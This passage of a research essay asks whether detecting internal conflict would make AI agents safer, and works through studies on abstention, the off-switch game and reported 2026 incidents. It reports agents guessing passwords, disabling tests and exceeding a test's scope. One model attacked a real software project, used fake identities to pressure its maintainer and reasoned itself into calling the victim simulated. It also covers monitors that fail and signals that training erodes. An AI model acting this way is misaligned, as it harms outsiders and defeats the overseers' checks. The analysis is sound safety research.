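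Correlation does not show whether confidence causes abstention, so in the third phase Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma, a model whose internal activations they could access. They selected 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 where the preference was weak. The difference between the groups' average activations gave them a direction, which they added or subtracted while Gemma processed 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained 28.2 per cent of the time. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per cent.

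The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. About 67.1 per cent of the effect passed through a shift of probability between the abstention option and the real answers. Another 26.2 per cent passed through a change in policy, meaning the model became more or less likely to abstain at the same level of confidence. They conclude that steering mainly changed the model's confidence and left its decision rule largely intact.

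The steering clearly changes behaviour, but the mediation result is weaker than it looks. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when option 5 was more probable than any real answer. Shifting probability away from option 5 is therefore almost the same as abstaining less, and would explain most of the effect regardless of what caused the shift. The steering direction came from the difference between answering and abstaining, so it may represent readiness to answer as well as confidence in the answer. A direction taken from the first phase, when the models could not abstain, would be a cleaner test.

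In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to choose 5 if their confidence was below a given threshold, which varied from 0 to 100 per cent. This time, choosing 5 meant deferring to an all-knowing model for advice. GPT-4o's first-phase confidence and the instructed threshold affected its choices about equally strongly, but it followed the instruction only loosely. When its confidence was 80 per cent and the threshold was 46 per cent, it should have answered, but it was equally likely to defer. Gemma hardly responded to the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well.

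The models' stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four, even after accounting for the probabilities, though it was a worse guide to whether the answer was right. Kumaran and colleagues take this as support for a second-order signal, but not proof. The model's internal activations contained no further information about correctness that helped predict abstention, so the model did not seem to be abstaining because of hidden information that its answers were wrong.

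This is some of the best evidence that a language model's internal state affects whether it commits to an answer. But it concerns confidence rather than conflict, because the experiments did not separate questions with two strong candidate answers from questions where the model was guessing. Kumaran and colleagues also stress that the models had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. They leave open whether a model that reasons explicitly uses confidence in the same way to decide when to backtrack, check a step or give up.

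### The off-switch game

A system may also defer because it is unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot whose objective is to do what is best for a human, but which is uncertain exactly what that is. The robot can take an action at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

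Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −12. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 on average. A human with sound judgment would allow a good action and stop a bad one, so waiting for the human's decision yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. The human's decision works like free information, which can't lower the expected result for someone who uses it well.

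People make mistakes, so the table shows how the average payoff changes when the human sometimes misjudges an action. It assumes the human judges good and bad actions equally reliably, and it includes a second robot that is 95 per cent sure its action is good.

| | Robot is 60% sure | Robot is 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1.2 | 8.9 |
| Wait for a human who is always right | 6.0 | 9.5 |
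| Wait for a human who is right 90% of the time | 4.9 | 8.5 |
| Wait for a human who is right half the time | 0.6 | 4.5 |

The less certain robot gains by waiting if the human is right more than 56 per cent of the time, while the more certain one gains only if the human is right more than 94 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the child switch it off. Artificially increasing the robot's uncertainty would give it more reason to wait, but they show that this also makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

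The result also requires that asking place no burden on the helper. In the first example, waiting for a perfect judge is worth 4.8 points more than acting, so waiting stops being worthwhile if the burden exceeds 4.8 points. That could easily happen with a robot that interrupts someone sixty times a day.

A more serious objection is that the robot may be uncertain about the wrong thing. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines an action that is worth 2 points to half of all people and −50 to the other half, and a safe alternative worth 1 point. A programming error gives some robots the wrong sign in their formula, so that they value the harmful outcome at +54. Such a robot prefers the action whichever kind of person it is dealing with, so nothing the human says can change its choice, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. Carey shows that building in obedience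 to the off switch solves the problem in this example, but only if the robot can't avoid the situation in which the switch works.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, using an example about deleting files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Code for version 1.0 is worth 3 points on the right system and −1 on the wrong one. Code for version 2.0 is worth 5 points on the right system and −5 on the wrong one, where it crashes the computer.

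If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which yields 1 point on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking, since little can go wrong, and asks only about the newer code. Asking every time is therefore not the best policy, even with a perfectly rational human. What a system tells the human when it defers can matter as much as whether it defers. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would rise to 2.

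### Whether agents stop when instructions conflict

Agents are language models that carry out tasks with tools, such as sending emails or editing files. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of whether they stop when they should. It contains 263 pairs of tasks written by an automated pipeline. The two tasks in a pair differ in a single detail, so that an agent should complete one and should refuse or ask for clarification in the other. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always declines would pass none. Among 17 models available by May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 59.5 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4 per cent.

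Agents had the most trouble with conflicts. They completed 90 per cent of the tasks with consistent constraints but stopped on only 41 per cent of the versions with contradictory ones. Their lowest pass rate was 28 per cent, on pairs that tested conflicting evidence, e.g. a file dated 2024 that a registry lists as 2025. They passed 67 per cent of the pairs in which a necessary tool was missing. An agent can always follow one of two contradictory instructions and ignore the other, but it can't finish a task without a necessary tool.

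In some cases, the agents evidently noticed the problem too late or did not act on it. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When the problem appeared only during the task, 74 per cent of failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information. The agents were no more likely to abstain from tasks that would change something than from tasks that only required a report. Under Chow's rule, they would abstain more readily from tasks that change something, because errors in those tasks are usually more serious.

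Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied the delay between seeing a problem and stopping. They gave eight models programming tasks with obstacles that only a person could remove, such as source files that the agent had no permission to change. In 98.6 per cent of runs, the agent saw enough to conclude that it needed help, after an average of about 7.5 steps. It then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and in 34.0 per cent of runs it continued until it reached the limit of 80 steps. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled tests.

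These runs resemble people who doubt that the ball costs 10 cents but give that answer anyway. However, Chen and colleagues used the tool outputs to determine when the evidence was sufficient, so an agent may have received all the evidence without concluding that it was stuck. That would be a failure of monitoring rather than control.

Adding a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it, reduced the share of runs that reached the limit from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent. Even without the tool, the agents could end a task and report that they had not verified the result. The experiment introduced the tool and the instructions together, so it can't show which mattered more.

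The smaller of two Qwen models rarely used the tool, so the researchers wrote a program that detected telltale sequences of errors and reminded the agent to review its options. Handovers rose from 16.3 to 42.5 per cent. When a script then removed the obstacle, the agent completed 21.8 per cent of the tasks, up from 7.6. The outside program did the monitoring and the model decided whether to hand over, the reverse of the arrangement that Cao and colleagues tested.

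Making handovers easier also had drawbacks. Ten runs ended with a request for help although the fault would have cleared after another attempt, and nine of them came from one model, GPT-5.6 Terra. That model's success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1 to 63.7 per cent. The agents almost always named the obstacle and the help they needed, but 35.7 per cent of the requests did not fully explain what the agent had already done or checked, so the next person would have to find that out.

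### Learning when to ask

When instructions are unclear, a model should ask the user a question rather than stop working, but models differ greatly in how often they ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each did 100 office tasks with important information missing. GPT-5.2 asked the user at least one question in 52 per cent of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, they were on average almost halfway through the task.

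Agents need to ask useful questions, not just more questions. *CONTRA* (2026) notes that coding agents may silently choose one reading of a request, but may also ask about things the user has already explained. Disagreement doesn't always mean a question is needed, since it can come from programming mistakes even when the request is clear. An agent can also have a good reason to ask when nothing conflicts. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has processed thousands of refunds below 100 dollars and should ask before issuing its first four-figure one.

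Chen and colleagues blame training that rewards agents for finishing tasks, and *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly argues that models mainly learn to answer, not to judge when they need clarification. Neither explanation comes from an experiment that varied the training. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared model generations. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than older ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points, while newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at completing tasks but worse at stopping. The Claude and Gemini results suggest that developers can improve how well agents judge when to stop.

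Direct training is one way to do so, as Tsvilodub and colleagues showed with their penalty on needless reasoning. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompts alone made models either ask about everything or ask questions too vague to help. They instead used reinforcement learning with two rewards. The first depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer, so a question gets no reward if the reply adds no information. The second is positive or negative depending on whether the model chose correctly between asking and answering, given whether the request was ambiguous. These rewards need training examples labelled with the correct answer and whether the request was ambiguous, and ordinary requests have neither label.

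## Would noticing conflict make a model safer?

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to email a customer database to an outside address. Training to be helpful favours sending it, and training to protect people's data favours holding back. If both responses are active and the agent detects this, it could think the request over or check with someone before anything leaves the company. The argument that conflict monitoring would make models safer has five premises:

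1. Harmful actions usually follow internal conflict.
2. The conflict is detectable before the action.
3. Detecting it makes the model pause.
4. Deliberating or deferring then leads to a better action.
5. The arrangement still works after further training and against hostile users.

Each premise applies only to the cases where the earlier ones held, so shortfalls multiply. As an invented example, suppose conflict comes before 50 of every 100 harmful actions, a detector catches 80 per cent of those conflicts in time, the model pauses in 70 per cent of the detected cases, and it finds a better action in 80 per cent of the pauses. That would prevent about 22 of the 100 harmful actions. If later training and hostile users undid a tenth of the benefit, the number prevented would fall to about 20. A measure that took little computation and prevented a fifth of harmful actions would be worth having,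 but no developer could rely on it alone.

### Torn, mistaken and settled models

The first premise is most plausible when a request sets two trained tendencies against each other. A user may ask for help getting into a relative's email account, perhaps because the relative has died. The model's tendency to be helpful favours giving instructions, but its concern for the account's owner favours declining. If the two are almost equally strong and the model gives the instructions, it has acted under conflict, so there was something for a monitor to detect.

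An agent might delete a folder of family photographs because it has mistaken the folder for a duplicate. It represents the deletion as harmless, and none of its other representations conflict with that, so it has no reason to hesitate.

A model with a settled bad aim may show no conflict either. If training has left it with a firm disposition to avoid replacement, misreporting a test result could be as straightforward for it as correcting a typo. Two representations conflict only if both push towards a response, and a model with a firm policy of lying may represent the truth without being inclined to state it. Deception therefore may not create conflict, even if a model has to represent the truth in order to hide it.

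Some real incidents have involved confident errors by models. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. In each prompt, the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the two shared a name and the company was reachable from the exercise network, and it almost never questioned this assumption. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which shows that it could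 respond to reasons for doubt when they were supplied.

A more serious case occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to break into a small test network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) recounts. After trying permitted approaches, the model tried a supply-chain attack. It submitted malicious code to a public software project, expecting a machine in the test network to download it. The project belonged to people with no connection to the test, and the model created fake identities to press its maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. According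 to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test, affecting real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this attack in simulation with several models. In runs where a model attacked, its written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Some attacks therefore followed a mention of harm, but more than 40 per cent did not, even for the model whose reasoning mentioned it most often.

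Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to internal conflict. A model may leave a conflict out of its chain of thought, as many did when a document contradicted their memory, or it may mention harm without any real tendency to stop. Still, the claim that conflict usually comes before harmful actions looks too strong. A defender of the argument could instead say that conflict comes before some harmful actions, and leave confident mistakes to other safeguards, such as a rule that an agent can't delete files without confirmation.

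### Catching the conflict in time

The security tests that Anthropic assessed each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor would have had many chances to detect a conflict before the worst actions. Useful signals also seem to appear early, since probes can tell contradictory documents from consistent ones before a model begins its answer.

Long tasks also give a model time to settle on the wrong interpretation. In 25 of the replays, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. It became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, although the evidence did not support this. If two interpretations competed at the start, the model may have settled on one before it acted. A monitor that checked only before the final step would then find the model confident.

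Anthropic found a similar effect of context in an incident from its own tests, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. During the incident, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of tool output from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to interpret the output as coming from a real system. The model could evidently recognise signs of a real system, but it interpreted them differently after hours of work on the task.

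Anthropic's analyses of the model's activations weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. If so, a monitor could detect remaining doubt even in a model that sounds confident. But detecting doubt falls well short of measuring conflict, because a model can be less confident than it sounds without internally representing a second action.

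A detector for this kind of conflict would also have to respond to conflicts between values. Researchers trained most existing probes on contradictions between facts, and these probes often transfer poorly to new subjects, so there is little reason to expect one to respond when a user's request threatens a stranger's interests. Researchers could train a detector on cases where interventions have shown that one internal representation pushes the model to comply and another pushes it to decline.

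### Whether the model stops

Järviniemi and colleagues tested what would have stopped Mythos 5. When an agent's history grows too long, the system replaces it with a summary and the agent continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating or stating outright that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the responses to its tool calls. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

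With about four additions, Mythos 5 called the attack harmful and out of scope more often than not, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. The attack stopped in most runs only when the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, and it still continued in 3 of 25.

Bot Mutiny reports the results of Anthropic's own replays, which are in the first four rows of the table. The last two rows show AISI's results.

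| Where the replay began | What the researchers changed | Runs with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Nothing | 83% |
| Before the attack | The model's earlier reasoning notes possible harm to people | 13% |
| Middle or late in the attack | Nothing | 98% |
| Middle or late in the attack | The transcript shows that the developers are real | 95% |
| Just before the malicious code | 16 additions indicate that the maintainer is real | 100% |
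| Just before the malicious code | The same additions, plus an instruction not to attack | 12% |

The drop from 83 to 13 per cent is the best support for the third premise. Once a concern about harm was part of the model's reasoning, it usually kept the attack from starting. Theron found something similar on a smaller scale, where models repaired more of their mistakes after a low confidence figure was inserted into a solution. In both experiments the researchers supplied the doubt, so neither shows that the model would have produced it at the right moment.

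Anthropic suggests that the model builds up "momentum" once an attack is under way. The replays are consistent with that idea but don't isolate the effect of timing, because the early edit changed the model's own reasoning while the later ones changed the evidence it saw. A worry in the model's own words may influence it more than a fact about a developer. Inserting the same sentence at both points would separate the two explanations, and inserting a neutral sentence of the same length would show how much any interruption helps.

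AISI's result looks like monitoring without control, since the model could identify the harm and went ahead anyway. But the model may have judged the attack harmful only because somebody asked. People who know that a shop closes at six can still arrive at half past because they didn't think about the closing time. If Mythos 5 did not consider harm while it was working on the task, nothing conflicted with the attack, and the failure lies in the first premise. The many attacks without any written concern support this interpretation. However, the model sometimes noticed that its summary contained contradictory statements about the maintainer and still continued, which is evidence against it.

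The gap between a model's answers and its behaviour also depends on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models that AISI compared often attacked in situations where they agreed that a real person would be harmed. When AISI asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of them, Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

In the PyPI incident, the model sometimes responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated. That was correct as far as finishing the task went, but to avoid harm it needed to compare the consequences in each case. Suppose finishing earns 1 point either way, and attacking a real system loses 100. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the system is real, attacking scores 1 − 20 = −19 points on average, and it is a bad choice at any chance above 1 per cent.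 The model therefore did not have to resolve its uncertainty to know that it should stop, but Anthropic found that it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Developers may be able to train models to stop when they notice harm. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The rate was 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. When these three newer Anthropic models did not try to deliver the code, their reasoning mostly referred to harm or the limits of the task.

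GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery either, but this is less reassuring because it mostly held back when it met or expected practical obstacles. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that they were in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2 per cent of runs. A model that stops because it suspects a test has noticed something, but it may not stop when it believes the situation is real.

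### Deliberation and rationalisation

Pausing over a conflict makes a model safer only if it leads to a better response. Much of the evidence that it can comes from training models to reason about rules. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI first had a model write answers with the relevant safety rules in its prompt, citing them in its chain of thought. They then trained on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that the model had to recall them. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward answers that a second model, which could see the rules, judged to comply. The trained models were harder to trick and also refused fewer harmless requests, so better reasoning about the rules evidently did more than make them cautious.

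Schoen and colleagues extended the method to covert behaviour, such as hiding sabotage from a user, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). After training, covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of test runs. The trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and this awareness made covert actions less likely, so the training accounts for only part of the fall.

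In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues taught older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also raised test scores, but did not improve results on separate audits. Learning to give reasons seems to generalise further than learning the right responses. It is less clear whether it generalises to a twenty-hour task, given how far Mythos 5's judgments and actions diverged.

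In all of this training, the models learn to reason about rules or dilemmas whether or not two responses compete, so the results support deliberation but don't show that conflict is the right trigger for it.

Research on bias gives mixed support for having models reconsider their answers. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce stereotyped thinking in people. The two best approaches they tested both had a model revise its own answer with guidance from these techniques, and one combined this revision with training. Average bias fell to as little as 2 per cent while accuracy on reasoning tasks stayed at 90 per cent. *CogBias* (2026), which covers a wider range of biases in three models, found that prompts meant to reduce bias worked well for one family of biases but made biases of judgment worse. A general instruction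 to be careful could therefore reduce bias or increase it, and guidance for the particular kind of mistake is more promising.

The main danger is that a model will use the pause to rationalise, reading the evidence to fit a conclusion it has already reached. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common, in 90 per cent of responses, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers have such files. About a third of responses made the circular argument that the exercise had to be solvable, so the attack must be the intended solution. Some treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although it was correct.

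All the invalid arguments were for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A careless but impartial reasoner would also sometimes mistake a simulated person for a real one. Less capable Claude models gave fewer invalid arguments than Mythos 5, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they describe their evidence about the cause as indirect.

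More thinking can make such reasoning worse, as in the drift-diffusion model when the evidence favors the wrong answer. A model that interprets each new observation as a sign that it is in a simulation biases the evidence itself, and it grows more confident with every step. Longer reasoning also hurts performance on unanswerable questions, but this problem is more specific because the right answer was available.

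In one of Anthropic's incidents, deliberation first misled a model and later helped it correct itself. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped its attack at once. But when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually kept attacking.

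Deferring to a person avoids some of these problems if that person is well placed to decide and the question is worth the effort of asking, as the off-switch game and Chow's rule require. The person still depends on what the model tells them. An agent that asks "May I continue with the simulated maintainer?" has already wrongly assumed that the maintainer is simulated, which is the judgment it needed help with. A useful request would include the original evidence so that the person can reach a different conclusion.

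### Training pressure and hostile users

A conflict signal can stop being informative once training rewards it. Suppose 1 in 100 of an agent's planned actions is harmful, and the signal is high before 80 per cent of harmful actions and 5 per cent of harmless ones. An action with a high signal then has a 14 per cent chance of being harmful. Now suppose a developer rewards the agent for deferring whenever the signal is high. The agent can earn this reward by producing the signal more often. If the signal becomes high before 90 per cent of harmful actions and 60 per cent of harmless ones, it detects more of the harmful actions, but an action with a high signal now has only a 1.5 per cent chance of being harmful.

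Penalising the signal creates the opposite problem. A model can reduce the penalty by resolving conflicts properly or by representing them in a form the probe misses, and the penalty doesn't distinguish between the two. Some of the networks Graves trained avoided the penalty for extra steps in a similar way.

Developers can keep the conflict signal out of the reward and use it only in deployment, so that training doesn't directly push the model to suppress it. Training can still do so indirectly. A hesitant agent finishes fewer tasks, so rewarding finished tasks may favour whatever reasoning reduces hesitation. A developer who tests several versions of a model and keeps the one with the fewest warnings also selects for a weaker signal, whether or not that version is safer.

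It is uncertain how strong the indirect pressure is. Anthropic found biased reasoning in transcripts from its reinforcement learning but did not see it become more common as training continued, which is evidence against the idea that the training tasks directly reward it. Adding more exercises aimed at alignment reduced biased reasoning on a test the company had kept out of training. This result is the best reply to the objection about training pressure, because it shows that further training can also improve how a model weighs evidence. However, it concerns the quality of reasoning, and researchers would need to test separately whether a conflict signal survives training.

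Hostile users are a further problem. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks* that conflicting demands can weaken reasoning models' safeguards. A conflict monitor would target the conflict that these attacks exploit, but it would have to work while that conflict is impairing the model's judgment. This is a reason to give the final decision to something other than that model.

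Many legitimate requests involve competing values, as when a nurse asks about a dangerous dose, a novelist wants a convincing poisoner, or a security engineer has to test a break-in. Suppose an assistant takes 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and the conflict signal is high before 5 of the harmful actions and 1 per cent of the rest. If every action with a high signal were referred to reviewers, they would receive about 1,005 referrals a day to catch 5 harmful actions. That is worthwhile only if catching one harmful action justifies reviewing at least 200 referrals, which may easily be true for attacks on other people's computers but impossible for mildly bad advice.

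A hostile user could exploit the reviewers' fatigue by submitting many harmless requests that trigger conflict in the model and hiding a harmful one among them. It would help to limit how many referrals one account can generate and to let the model resolve low-stakes conflicts without referring them to reviewers.

### A monitor inside the model or outside it

An outside system could detect the conflict or decide how to respond, instead of leaving both to the model. A model that uses its own conflict signal can respond in the middle of a chain of thought and change its plan, while an outside system may only be able to block an action or call a person. But the outside system doesn't need the model's cooperation, so it can block an attack that the model has persuaded itself to carry out.

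When Anthropic compared several outside monitors on its security incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. The cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and the classifiers in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning afterwards caught the other incidents but would have missed the one in which Mythos 5 uploaded the package, because the model's argument that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion.

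The monitor therefore has to be independent of the model's argument as well as outside the model. This is easier if it looks at actions and their targets. Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July it attributed the attacks to Claude's belief that the targets were part of a simulation. In September it acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on Claude's statements about what it believed.

A fresh copy of the same model may be a useful compromise. It has the knowledge needed to understand the task but hasn't built up reasons to continue. The copies of Mythos 5 that saw single tool outputs judged them better than the model doing the task did. The trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, where the model was worst at detecting its own mistakes, is consistent with this. When an agent is about to contact a stranger or publish code, the system could show a fresh copy the planned action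 and the original evidence, without the agent's reasoning, and ask who might be harmed. A copy would still share any bias that doesn't depend on context, so the riskiest actions would need review by a person or a different model.

Systems outside a model can also read its internal states. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how Anthropic does this in audits of its Mythos 5.2 model. An investigator examines each transcript with tools for reading activations, and a judge scores how far an internal state, such as awareness of being tested, affected the model's behaviour. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the readings linked such awareness to a specific choice. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour. An audit for conflict could use the same procedure but would face the same objection,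 unless the auditors also altered the conflict signal and measured the change in behaviour.

Models can partly control their own activations, so measurements of those activations are not completely independent of the model. These measurements should count as one source of evidence alongside a record of what the model did.

A monitor inside the model consists of the same weights that training adjusts, so one update can change both the behaviour and the check on it. Training leaves a separate probe unchanged but may shift the activations it reads, so a probe that used to work can fail without any visible sign. After each round of training, developers can retest the probe on cases where they have created the conflict themselves. They can test the model's own reports in the same way, but it is harder to tell whether the reports have become less accurate or the model has learned to give the answers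 testers want.

In the example at the start, the model paused in 70 per cent of detected cases and found a better action in 80 per cent of its pauses. If an outside system instead read the same signal and blocked the action in 95 per cent of detected cases, the number of harmful actions prevented would rise from 20 to 34 in every 100. A perfect detector with a perfect block could prevent at most 50, because the other 50 involve no conflict.
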